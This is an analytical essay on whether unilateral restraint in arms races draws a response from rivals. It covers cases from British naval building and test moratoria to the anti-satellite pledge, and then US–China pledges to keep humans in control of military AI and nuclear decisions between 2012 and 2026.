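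It is also debatable whether the moratorium followed Osgood's plan. Schneider and colleagues report that the political scientist Alexander George thought it was too conditional. They add that when the United States refused to join, Soviet leaders accused it of inflexibility, so the gesture led to some of the hostile exchanges it was meant to replace.

### The autumn of 1991

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and short-range nuclear missiles worldwide. It would also remove short-range nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines, and take its bombers off alert. He called on the Soviet Union to do the same. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar measures eight days later, and Boris Yeltsin added to them in January 1992.

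Bush could have sought a treaty, but the last one on long-range weapons had taken nine years. *Arms Control's Enduring Worth*, an article from the end of the Cold War, reports that some people already thought arms talks could only get in the way of unilateral cuts. The failed coup against Gorbachev in August made speed much more important. Thousands of small nuclear weapons were scattered across a collapsing country, and both governments wanted to move them somewhere safer before someone lost control of them.

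The American weapons had also lost most of their purpose. By the time Bush gave up the artillery shells meant to stop a Soviet advance through Germany, Germany had reunited and the Warsaw Pact had dissolved. Edelman (2021), in *Arms Control*, notes that many arms controllers regard 1988 to 1998 as a golden age, when treaties and parallel unilateral steps went together. The steps may have worked so well because the rivalry was already ending.

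Neither side could inspect the other's actions. Russia later claimed to have cut its short-range weapons by about three-quarters, but American officials accused it of not keeping all its promises, and it is thought to retain between one and two thousand. The United States withdrew most of its own short-range weapons from abroad. Nobody insisted on proof in 1991, because moving most of the weapons quickly mattered more than being certain about the rest. The lack of proof became a problem when relations later worsened and the two sides had no agreed way to settle what each had kept.

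### The anti-satellite pledge

In April 2022 the United States became the first country to promise not to carry out destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which fly up from Earth and hit a satellite. Five months earlier, Russia had destroyed one of its own satellites with such a missile, creating more than 1,800 pieces of debris large enough to track, according to Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium*. China's 2007 test created more than 3,500 pieces, and over 2,500 of them were still in orbit 18 years later.

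The promise is easy to check. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022) reported that the State Department called it "verifiable and attributable by many parties", and anyone with good radar can see a satellite break into fragments.

The United States also gave up little by making the announcement. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) observed that the country depends heavily on satellites, so debris hurts it more than most, and that since the Cold War it had never said it meant to field a dedicated anti-satellite weapon. The wording of the announcement does not rule out developing one. The Secure World Foundation (2022) thought the announcement only confirmed what had implicitly been American policy since 2008. Its later briefing adds that the weapons are not very useful in war, partly because the debris also threatens the attacker's satellites and everyone would know who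 had fired.

By January 2025, 37 other countries had made the same promise. The total was still 38 in August 2026, according to a European Union statement reported in The Brussels Times' *EU warns of rising threats in space*. Of the 37, 27 are members of the European Union, which made the commitment collectively in 2023, according to SpaceNews. None of the 37 had carried out such a test. Only four countries have, and three of them, Russia, China and India, have not made the promise. SpaceNews (2023) reported that when the UN General Assembly voted in December 2022 to encourage countries not to carry out these tests, 155 were in favour, nine were against, including Russia and China, and nine abstained, including India.

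Russia and China objected on substantive grounds. For years they have promoted a treaty against placing weapons in orbit. Common Dreams' *Accusing China of Weapon Test* (2026) explains that the United States rejects the treaty because it would do too little about weapons on the ground and could not be verified. Each side wants to limit the weapons that worry it most. The Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* describes the same split in UN talks. Some governments argued that a ban on testing leaves out the development and use of weapons, and others disagreed over missile defences, which use much of the same technology as anti-satellite weapons.

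Russia's 2021 test appears to be the last publicly known test of the kind the pledge covers. The lack of tests since then might be a sign of tacit restraint, but such tests were rare before the pledge too. The Arms Control Association's article counts 16 destructive anti-satellite tests of all kinds since 1968, an average of one every three or four years.

Competition has continued in areas outside the pledge. In September 2026 the US Air Force secretary, Troy Meink, confirmed that the United States had put weapons in orbit but did not say what they were, according to the Los Angeles Times' *There's a lack of transparency in what space weapons nations are pursuing* (2026). In late October China tested a weapon about 200 miles up, designed to hit satellites with a solid object. CBS News' *Pentagon confirms China tested a space weapon* cites sources who said that the test left no dangerous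 debris, so it may not have broken the American rule even if China had accepted that rule. There is little evidence that the pledge has slowed the race in space, though an official who only wanted to keep debris out of orbit might be fairly satisfied.

### Measuring reciprocity

Individual cases can mislead, so political scientists have also looked for reciprocity across the whole Cold War. They use event data, which are records of countries' public actions toward each other, coded from news reports. Researchers score each event by how friendly or hostile it was. A state's net cooperation in a month is its total score for friendly acts minus its total for hostile ones.

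The best-known study, Goldstein and Freeman's *Three-Way Street* (1990), analysed American, Soviet and Chinese behaviour between 1948 and 1989. It tracked how each country behaved towards each of the other two, which gave six series. Goldstein and Freeman predicted each series from the recent past of all six, a method known as vector autoregression. If past American behaviour and past Soviet behaviour together predict Soviet behaviour better than the Soviet past alone, this is evidence that the Soviet Union was responding to America. Goldstein and Freeman could then add an unexpected friendly act to the equations and calculate how the other countries would react over the following months.

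Goldstein and Freeman found that the United States, the Soviet Union and China reciprocated, and that their relations improved unevenly, with setbacks after each advance. Schneider and colleagues report that the most effective strategy in the simulations was a version of Osgood's plan in which one side steadily increased its cooperation. In a later article, *U.S.-Soviet-Chinese Relations*, Goldstein and Freeman (1991) criticised earlier studies for measurement errors and for mostly leaving China out. Goldstein's approach produced similar results in the Middle East, where *Reciprocity, Triangularity, and Cooperation in the Middle East, 1979-97* found that nearly all the pairs of states in lasting conflicts that it examined reciprocated.

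This is good evidence that governments respond to how others treat them, but weaker evidence about arms, because a state can raise the score by answering a friendly speech with another while its factories keep producing weapons as before. A simulated initiative also assumes that the rival would react to a deliberate campaign as it reacted to ordinary surprises in the past, but a suspicious government might treat the campaign as a trick. An earlier study by Michael McGinnis and John Williams found that one-sided changes of policy and other surprises had little effect on the US–Soviet rivalry between 1948 and 1978.

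Schneider and colleagues tested Gorbachev's initiatives more directly, using 504 months of data from 1948 to 1989. Allowing for American behaviour, they asked whether Soviet net cooperation rose when Gorbachev took power, when he announced his unilateral steps, or both. Net cooperation jumped by about 35 points a month when he took power in March 1985, and it stayed higher. His initiatives made no significant difference, alone or in combination with the change of leader.

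Schneider and colleagues measured how the Soviet Union treated the United States, whereas Osgood predicted how the United States would treat the Soviet Union. They also tested for an effect in the month of each announcement, but Osgood expected the effect to build up slowly. Their result therefore doesn't test Osgood's plan, although critics of unilateral restraint could cite it as a failure of that plan. It mostly suggests that the initiatives were one part of a broader change in Soviet policy.

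In their other results, reciprocity varied widely between presidencies. When American net cooperation rose by one point, Soviet net cooperation in the same month was 0.56 points higher under Truman, 0.03 under Johnson and 0.46 under Reagan. These numbers play the same role for diplomacy as Richardson's reaction terms for arms. A strategy that depends on the rival responding might have worked in 1950 or 1985 and failed in 1966, and a government could not have known beforehand which period it was in. The figures may also overstate the Soviet response, because the Americans could have been responding to the Soviets in the same month.

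### The case against restraint

Sceptics like to quote Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on a January 1981 Senate hearing records that his successor, Caspar Weinberger, said Brown had summed up the Soviet build-up well: "When we build they build. When we stop they build." A former official interviewed in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs* remembered a harsher version, in which the Soviets built even more when the Americans cut. He pointed out that the United States had stopped at 1,000 intercontinental missiles and about 40 missile submarines, while the Soviet Union went on to 1,600 and 62.

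Only the harsher of the two versions describes an opportunist, and Brown's own evidence supports the milder one. In his *Department of Defense Annual Report Fiscal Year 1980* (1979), he wrote that Soviet programmes had mostly not responded to American and allied ones for more than a decade. Soviet military spending had grown at about the same rate as the Soviet economy. He thought part of the build-up made up for cuts Khrushchev had made earlier.

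Weinberger concluded that the best way to get the Soviets to stop was to build, but this does not follow from the remark he quoted. If the Soviet Union ignored American restraint because it was following its own plan, it would probably have ignored an American build-up too. Building might still have been a sensible way to keep up with the Soviets.

The 1970s were also a poor test of restraint. American budgets fell mainly because the Vietnam War was ending, not because the government was inviting the Soviets to respond. The United States kept its missile numbers steady but put several warheads on many of them, so the number of warheads in its long-range nuclear force more than doubled over the decade. A Soviet planner who counted warheads would have seen little restraint to reciprocate. Brown found no evidence that the Soviets would reciprocate restraint "except where specific and verifiable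 arms control agreements are negotiated", an exception that people who quote him tend to leave out.

In RAND's *Gorbachev and GRIT*, Richard Bitzinger asks whether arms control in the late 1980s succeeded because of Gorbachev's unilateral actions or in spite of them. The largest cuts came from treaties. In the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, the Soviet Union agreed to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States, on terms close to those Reagan had proposed in 1981. In December 1988 Gorbachev announced that he would cut his armed forces by 500,000 troops without waiting for NATO. NATO did not announce a matching cut, though it signed a treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe two years later.

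One reading is that Gorbachev's gestures convinced Western governments that he was serious and so made the treaties possible. Another is that the West stood firm and accepted one concession after another. Schneider and colleagues summarise the argument of Condoleezza Rice, then a Soviet specialist, that Gorbachev had few options and made a virtue of Soviet weakness. But they found no sharp turn in American behaviour when Reagan took office, because relations had already worsened under Carter, which makes it harder to credit Reagan's toughness in particular. In *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*, Zubok describes a more personal motive, moral revulsion at nuclear weapons. If that drove Gorbachev, he might have made many of the same cuts with a different American president in office.

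### When rivals answered

Schneider and colleagues cite work by George Downs and David Rocke on when a large cooperative gesture is likely to succeed. The rival must not prefer an arms race to joint restraint, it must be able to read the gesture clearly, and the leader who makes the gesture must be willing to wait for results. The first two conditions separate the six cases reasonably well:

| One-sided act | Could the rival check it? | Did the rival want to stop too? | What the rival did |
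|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1906–07 | Yes | No | Built faster |
| United States, 1963 | Yes | Yes, for atmospheric tests | Signed a treaty within two months |
| United States, 1969 | Only in part | No | Signed a treaty and secretly broke it |
| Soviet Union, 1985–87 | Yes, except perhaps for small tests | No | Kept testing and later agreed to talks |
| United States, 1991 | Only in part | Yes | Announced similar steps in eight days |
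| United States, 2022 | Yes | Not on these terms | Russia, China and India have not joined |

A rival's response to one-sided restraint seems to depend more on its aims than on whether it can verify the restraint. Germany could see every British shipyard and still built faster, while in 1991 Gorbachev reciprocated American measures that he could not inspect. Verification matters more for whether restraint lasts. The 1963 test-ban treaty lasted because the parties could detect cheating, whereas the Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention for about 20 years and the United States could not prove it.

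The reasoning risks being circular if the only evidence that a rival wanted to stop is that it did. Most of these cases have separate evidence of what the rival wanted. Reagan's officials said openly that they wanted to keep testing, and Khrushchev agreed to talks before Kennedy made his pledge. The evidence is weakest for the Soviet Union in 1969, when different parts of the government probably wanted different things. Diplomats negotiated a convention while scientists and officers planned to get round it.

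Gorbachev waited nearly 19 months without getting the United States to halt its own tests, so patience alone was not enough. What the rival was asked to give up also mattered. Kennedy asked the Soviets to give up atmospheric tests, which both sides could replace with underground ones. Britain asked Germany to accept second place at sea, and the United States asked China and Russia to give up a weapon that threatens American satellites while it kept its own missile defences. A state that is ahead can hold back more easily, but its rival then has more to lose by agreeing.

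### Cheap restraint and good timing

Governments tend to choose restraint when they give up little by it or when relations are already improving, which makes it hard to tell what the restraint itself achieved. Suppose historians study 100 moments in various rivalries, 50 when relations were improving and 50 when they were worsening. Rivals cut their forces in 60% of the improving moments and 10% of the worsening ones, whatever the other side does. Governments announce restraint in 40 of the improving moments and 10 of the worsening ones. Rivals would then cut their forces in 50% of the moments with announced restraint and 20% of those without it, even though the restraint had no effect.

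| | Good moments | Bad moments | Rivals that cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint announced | 40, of which 24 led to cuts | 10, of which 1 led to cuts | 25 of 50 (50%) |
| No restraint announced | 10, of which 6 led to cuts | 40, of which 4 led to cuts | 10 of 50 (20%) |

In this example, restraint appears to raise the chance of a cut from 20% to 50%, even though it has no effect. The two cases that best support going first, those of 1963 and 1991, both came when relations were improving.

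The record can also understate what restraint can achieve. A state that gives up a weapon it doesn't want gives its rival little reason to feel safer, so the rival may not respond even if it would have responded to a larger concession. The anti-satellite pledge is probably an example. Its failure to win over Russia and China is weak evidence of what they would do if the United States offered to limit its missile defences or its weapons in orbit.

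A better test would be a step that required sacrifice, taken while relations were bad and for reasons unrelated to the rival. Gorbachev's moratorium comes closest, since it stopped Soviet tests for nearly 19 months while the United States kept testing. But he announced it after the two sides had agreed to reopen arms talks, and Schneider and colleagues found that the improvement in Soviet behaviour could be dated almost as well to December 1984, three months before he took power.

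## What rivals did after pledges of restraint in military AI

No nuclear power has publicly halted a military AI programme and asked a rival to do the same, as Gorbachev did with nuclear tests. Governments have instead promised to keep people in charge of particular decisions, or proposed rules for all countries. The United States and China made four such pledges between 2012 and 2023, some with allies. In 2024 they made one together, which is the best evidence so far that a rival will reciprocate restraint in military AI.

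### The Pentagon's directive of 2012

On 21 November 2012 the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, probably the first public policy of any government on autonomous weapons. It applied the loose standard of "appropriate" human judgment to weapons that can select and attack targets once activated.

Most weapons with some autonomy could still go through the normal purchasing process. These included missiles that home in on a target a person has chosen, guns that defend a ship against a sudden barrage while the crew watches, and jammers that interfere with equipment without killing anyone. Anything more autonomous needed approval from three senior officials before development began and again before troops received it. The deputy defence secretary could waive this requirement in urgent cases.

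The directive therefore did not ban any weapons. It slowed the approval of one class of weapon, but foreign governments had no way to find out which weapons had gone to the three officials or what the officials had decided. The directive was also partly an alternative to a ban. On ChinaTalk, Chris McGuire linked it to American opposition to treaties on "killer robots", because he thinks armed forces will probably need fully autonomous weapons once the technology is ready.

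Neither China nor Russia published an equivalent of the directive, but the United States had shown little restraint for them to reciprocate. In November 2014 the Pentagon announced the Third Offset, which gave autonomy a central place. There is little sign that the directive made as strong an impression on PLA researchers as the Third Offset did, and a Chinese planner who read about both had good reason to pay more attention to the Third Offset.

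### China's call for a ban

On 13 April 2018 Chinese diplomats in Geneva said that China wanted a short protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. They were speaking at a meeting of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. China did not want to ban development, and its proposal would still let states design, test and stockpile these weapons.

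The definition was narrow too. In a paper for the same meeting, China listed five characteristics of the weapons it meant: they are lethal, act without human control from start to finish, cannot be stopped once they have started, kill regardless of circumstances or targets, and learn to do things that people did not expect. A weapon apparently needs all five to meet the definition. A drone that picks its own targets but returns when an operator recalls it would be allowed, and so would one that attacks only tanks. Few commanders would want a weapon that met the whole definition, and the law of war already prohibits indiscriminate attacks.

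Compliance would have been hard to check, because whether an operator can recall a drone depends on its software. Elsa Kania pointed out at the time that, on the day of the Geneva statement, the Chinese air force had published details of a contest for autonomous drone swarms. China may have wanted to embarrass the United States without limiting its own programmes. A more charitable reading is that Chinese officials worry about weapons they cannot stop, and defined the ban around that worry. In 2022 they used the same five features to separate "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from "acceptable" ones.

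The United States and Russia opposed a new treaty both before and after the Chinese statement. China itself was cautious when other countries took up the subject. In November 2023, the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The resolution only called the matter urgent and asked for a report on governments' views, but Russia voted against it and China abstained, according to the United Nations.

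### Human control of nuclear weapons

The United States made its pledge on nuclear weapons in a single sentence of the Nuclear Posture Review that the Pentagon published in October 2022. It promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. As Pranay Vaddi told ChinaTalk, this was the first such pledge by any of the five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers, and Britain and France adopted versions of it later that year.

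The order of publication was more complicated than Vaddi remembered. The Pentagon sent Congress a classified version of the American review in March 2022. In June, Britain's defence ministry wrote that it would keep human political control of its nuclear weapons however it used AI. The United States, Britain and France then made a joint commitment in a paper for that summer's conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, before the American review was public. The three governments were probably coordinating throughout, so the British and French statements are weak evidence that one country's restraint leads others to follow, and no evidence that it leads rivals to do so.

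The word "informing" adds the most to the American pledge because it extends the promise beyond the launch order to the warnings and assessments that a president relies on. But a human in the loop can still work with a great deal of software, and the pledge sets no minimum for how much that person must check, so an officer who spends ten seconds approving a machine's assessment of an attack might satisfy it.

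A rival cannot see the software and orders involved, so it can only compare the pledge with what commanders say in public. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes two heads of US Strategic Command. In October 2024, one said that advanced AI would give the United States "decision advantage". In March 2026, his successor called AI and machine learning "now integral" to the command's mission because they help it interpret vast streams of data. Both remarks are consistent with the pledge, but a Chinese officer could reasonably conclude from them that the pledge restricts very little.

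### The 2023 declaration

In February 2023 the US State Department published a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Governments that endorse it agree to carry out legal reviews, put senior officials in charge of the most consequential uses, train operators, test systems thoroughly and be able to switch off any that act in unintended ways. The declaration is not binding, bans no weapons and does not provide for inspections.

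The first version also included the sentence about human control of nuclear weapons, but the revised version that the United States opened for endorsement that November omitted it. Although the American pledge of 2022 still stood, countries could now support the general rules without taking a position on nuclear command.

By the end of 2024, 58 countries had endorsed the declaration, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea. China and Russia had not. The declaration may have improved how American allies test and buy AI, but it is hard to find any effect on the countries the United States arms against.

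### How China came to agree

American officials had wanted a Chinese commitment from the start. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, for which McGuire worked, recommended that the United States affirm that only people can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and that it seek similar commitments from China and Russia. The United States made its own commitment in 2022. Before Biden and Xi met near San Francisco in November 2023, newspapers reported that they might announce a joint pledge on AI in nuclear command, but the two leaders agreed only to hold talks on AI.

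In May 2024 a State Department official publicly invited China and Russia to match the American, British and French statements. The US and China held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva that month, but BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024) suggests that the talks did not deal with nuclear decisions. In July China suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. In September China declined to endorse a document from an international summit in Seoul that included a sentence almost identical to the American one of 2022.

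On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also agreed that their countries should develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner". The White House published this wording, and BusinessLIVE reported that the official Chinese summary echoed it.

The statement left out the American wording about informing and executing decisions. It covers only the decision itself, so a country could let AI generate every warning and option without breaking it, as long as a person made the choice. The phrase "prudent and responsible" was close to one that China had used in an October 2023 initiative on AI governance. The statement looks like a compromise that kept the American principle in its shortest form and included some of China's language.

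China does not appear to have given up anything it wanted when Xi reached the agreement in Lima in 2024. The Communist Party already had its own reason to be wary of weapons that act without orders, and there is no public evidence that the PLA planned to let a machine launch nuclear weapons. In *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, Saltini (2023) found that all five recognised nuclear powers already stressed human oversight of nuclear decisions, though it was unclear how far they meant the same thing by it. Her study, funded by the State Department, drew on confidential discussions among experts from the five countries. If she was right, Xi agreed to a position that Chinese experts had already expressed the year before.

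The statement did not require China to stop building missiles, and China has continued to build them. The Pentagon estimated in 2023 that China had 500 operational warheads. By November 2026, the Associated Press put the arsenal at more than 600 in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026).

China did make a concession by saying anything about nuclear policy. It had long resisted discussing nuclear weapons with the United States, partly because its arsenal is so much smaller, and McGuire told ChinaTalk that Chinese officials are rarely willing to comment on nuclear policy. Agreeing to even one sentence might have made further statements harder to refuse. Beijing probably saw that as the main drawback, but so far it has been minor. In September 2026, Daryl Kimball wrote in Arms Control Today that the nuclear powers had not held sustained discussions on how each would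 put human control into practice.

Vaddi, who helped negotiate with China, considered it a win to get the same sentence into both governments' accounts of a meeting, but said he "wouldn't call it an agreement".

The sequence still fits Osgood's plan for reducing tension better than anything else in military AI. The United States made a pledge without waiting for a reply, invited its rival to match it, kept asking after several refusals, and got a partial answer two years later. Because American officials had already made the promise, no one could object that they were demanding something they would not do themselves. But Osgood wanted the steps to get larger, and neither country followed Lima with a larger one before Biden left office two months later.

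### Russia's position

Russia has not joined the statements on AI and nuclear use. Its nuclear doctrine leaves the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president, and Putin kept this rule when he approved a new version three days after the Lima meeting. This may be much the same commitment in practice, but the doctrine does not mention AI, and Perimeter was supposed to work when the president was already dead.

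Saltini included Russia among the countries that stress human oversight, so its silence probably doesn't mean that it plans to automate its launches. Russia had other reasons to stay out. The organisers of the 2023 and 2024 international summits did not invite it after it invaded Ukraine, and it was unlikely to welcome an American request during the war.

The three-way summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 was an obvious opportunity for Russia to show any pressure it felt from China's assent. Trump, Xi and Putin reaffirmed there that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, without setting a date. Putin said afterwards that nobody would have to comply with the declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). American officials announced an understanding on military AI after the trip,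 but described it as between the United States and China.

### Fewer signatures

Since 2023 governments have held three summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, usually called REAIM. Each produced a non-binding document:

| Summit | Countries that endorsed the document | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No |
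| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 present | No | No |

The A Coruña document asked governments for human oversight, careful risk assessment and testing, and some openness about how they use AI in war. Its signatories included Britain, France, Germany, Canada, South Korea and Ukraine. Mark Tsagas, a law lecturer at the University of East London, argues that the American and Chinese refusals to sign made other countries more hesitant, according to Hayadan's *Fear of aiding the enemy is hindering international agreements*. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments were in a prisoner's dilemma.

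The prisoner's dilemma explains why a country might sign a pledge and then build anyway, but not why it would refuse to sign, because a signature on a non-binding document changes none of the payoffs. A purely cynical government would sign every such pledge. Officials who refuse must think that signing could hurt them, perhaps because critics at home and abroad could quote the pledge against them, or because voluntary principles might harden into law.

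American explanations point to that second worry. The United States voted for a UN resolution on military AI in 2024 but against a similar one in 2025, which gave states three days in 2026 to exchange views. American diplomats said the 2025 resolution risked starting down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The General Assembly adopted it by 167 votes to 5, with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi also voting against.

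The United States objected to international rules in general, regardless of what China or Russia had done. In his June 2026 memorandum, Trump does blame competitors who deploy AI with little regard for human oversight, so fear that rivals would exploit American restraint may be part of the reason. But a change of president explains the timing better than any change in Chinese behaviour.

### Votes at the United Nations

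Support for rules on autonomous weapons has hardly changed among countries as a whole. In the First Committee, resolutions on the subject got 164 votes in 2023, 161 in 2024, 156 in 2025 and 163 in October 2026. The 2024 and 2025 counts come from Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). Small differences mean little, because attendance varies. The full Assembly adopted the 2025 text a few weeks after the committee by 164 votes to 6, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

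In December 2025 the UN General Assembly demanded that people keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including any that use AI. United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists 118 countries in favour, 9 against and 44 abstaining. The United States, Britain and France voted against the resolution, three years after promising human control themselves. Russia, Israel and North Korea also voted against it, but China did not.

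The three Western powers' votes may have been consistent with their pledges. The resolution calls for human control over whole systems, while their pledges cover the actions that matter most to a decision. A government that uses software to route messages or filter sensor data might not want the Assembly to decide whether a human controls that software. The resolution was also part of a push for nuclear disarmament, which these countries tend to vote against. Still, a state that makes a voluntary promise and then votes against a similar demand from 118 others gives its rivals reason to wonder how much it wants to be bound by that promise.

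### The review conference in Geneva

The review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons began on 16 November 2026. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by the end of the year. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed starting negotiations on a set of rules, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

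They got less than they wanted when, early on 21 November, the conference agreed that government experts should spend two years developing an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling this a "significant achievement" because a binding treaty remains possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity and pointed to the 163 votes of the previous month.

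The convention works by consensus, so one country can block what all the others want. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, and Russia's procedural objections led to the cancellation of several formal meetings, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The majority could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, but the countries with the most advanced weapons might not join it.

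The conference shows one limit of pledges by countries that have little to restrain. If Panama promises never to build a fully autonomous missile, Russia has no reason to respond. A hundred such promises might put moral pressure on Russia or the United States, but after more than a decade of talks, that pressure has led to a softer text for them to accept and has not changed their stated policy.

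### Washington and Beijing in 2026

While the United States was voting against global rules, it was opening separate talks with China. When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments set up a dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. The next exchange was due by November, according to the White House account reported in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry said the two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

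None of this required either side to hold back. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quoted Trump as saying the same weekend that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He thought the Chinese wanted to stop American progress because America was at least a year ahead. Someone using Jervis's deterrence model would likewise interpret a rival's offer of restraint as an attempt by the weaker side to close the gap.

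On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a broader purpose, which was for the United States and China to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Ten days later, after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent announced that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions.

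Bessent gave more than one version of the rule. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first says that people should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He then says that AI should not be autonomous for "major" military actions, and later that a human must be involved in launching any major operation. The first version would rule out a drone that chooses its own target, while the last would permit a fleet of such drones if a general had ordered the attack.

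Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and added that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). In the more general Chinese account, Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against the risks of AI and ensure it always remains under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Both governments had published the same sentence about a specific decision in 2024, whereas the detail in 2026 came from an American minister's television interview.

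The different promises of human control since 2022 vary a good deal in what they cover:

| Statement | What people must control | Who accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| American review, 2022 | Actions critical to informing or carrying out a president's nuclear decisions | United States, with similar wording from Britain and France |
| Lima, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | United States and China |
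| UN resolution, 2025 | Nuclear command systems as a whole | 118 countries, but not the United States, Russia, Britain or France |
| Shenzhen, 2026 | The launch of major military operations, in Bessent's last version | United States and, by Bessent's account, China |

TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the Shenzhen understanding would work or be monitored. Its broadest version would be a serious restriction. Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command seven weeks before the understanding, and nothing since suggests he has changed its plans. Bessent said the understanding had nothing to do with competition and that America had to stay ahead. In a speech at the same summit, Trump opposed "globalist" regulation of AI, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*.

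Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit near Miami. A joint text that defined a "major" operation would improve on the general statement from Shenzhen. If they only issued another general statement, it would suggest that both governments like the subject because it lets them agree without giving up weapons.

### Proposals with more content

Experts from the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held an unofficial dialogue on AI and security for several years. Before one of the 2026 summits, two participants published proposals to turn human control into more definite rules. The proposals addressed a danger that the Lima pledge did not cover, an attack on nuclear command systems by software acting on its own.

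Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposed that only people should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on another country's nuclear command systems or its most important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed similar limits and a military hotline for incidents involving AI, according to BOL News. He also wants the two countries to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, because otherwise both could claim to have it while giving their machines very different levels of autonomy.

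In one scenario, one country's defensive system detects something suspicious on a network and responds automatically. The other country takes this for a deliberate attack and retaliates before officials on either side have worked out what happened. A promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches would not prevent the first two steps. A hotline might, provided it was answered, but experts question how well the existing military line between the two countries would work in a fast-moving crisis.

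Neither government has adopted the proposals. They would probably require both countries to give up more than the Lima statement did, since an automatic cyber defence that has to wait for a person may be too slow to work, and each country may want to be able to disrupt the other's command systems in a war. Accepting them would therefore be better evidence of restraint. Some of the proposals would require smaller concessions than others, and the incident channel from the September summit already resembles part of Jiang's hotline.

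The most specific step in the United States came in July 2026, when the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a ban on AI making a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The ban would put part of the 2022 pledge into law. A president can drop a sentence from a policy review alone, whereas Congress would have to vote to repeal a law. The committee's approval was only a first step, and the ban does not cover AI in nuclear targeting, which the armed forces are more likely to want. In June, Senator Mark Kelly introduced two other bills to preserve human responsibility and skills as the armed forces adopt AI. Congress had passed neither of them by late November.

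The Senate did not make its ban conditional on China or Russia doing the same. If the ban becomes law, it will be a small act of unilateral restraint with a clear date, so researchers could look for a response. China has no independent legislature to pass a matching law, so a Chinese response would have to take another form, such as a published order to the PLA or a proposal to restore the longer American wording of 2022.

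### Why a rival might agree

When a rival makes a similar promise, it may be copying the first country, acting for its own reasons, giving in to pressure, or agreeing because the promise requires little of it. More than one of these can be true at once, but each leads to different expectations about what the rival will do next.

If China were imitating the United States, it would use similar wording and accept the idea wherever it appeared. The Lima sentence does come from the American one, but China had turned down the longer version in Seoul two months earlier, which suggests that it did not simply adopt an American norm. This evidence isn't decisive, because the Seoul document contained many other principles, and China may have objected to those or to the forum itself.

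China would plausibly have behaved the same way without the American pledge, because its leadership had its own reasons to forbid a machine from starting a nuclear war. If so, the United States obtained a public statement of an existing policy. That statement still has some value, because an American planner who had feared a Chinese dead hand might now think one slightly less likely.

American officials applied diplomatic pressure by asking repeatedly, for about six months in public and longer in private. There is no sign that they offered anything in return or made threats. Other countries have applied broader but weaker pressure. Most countries have voted for rules on autonomous weapons four years in a row, but the United States and Russia still oppose a binding treaty.

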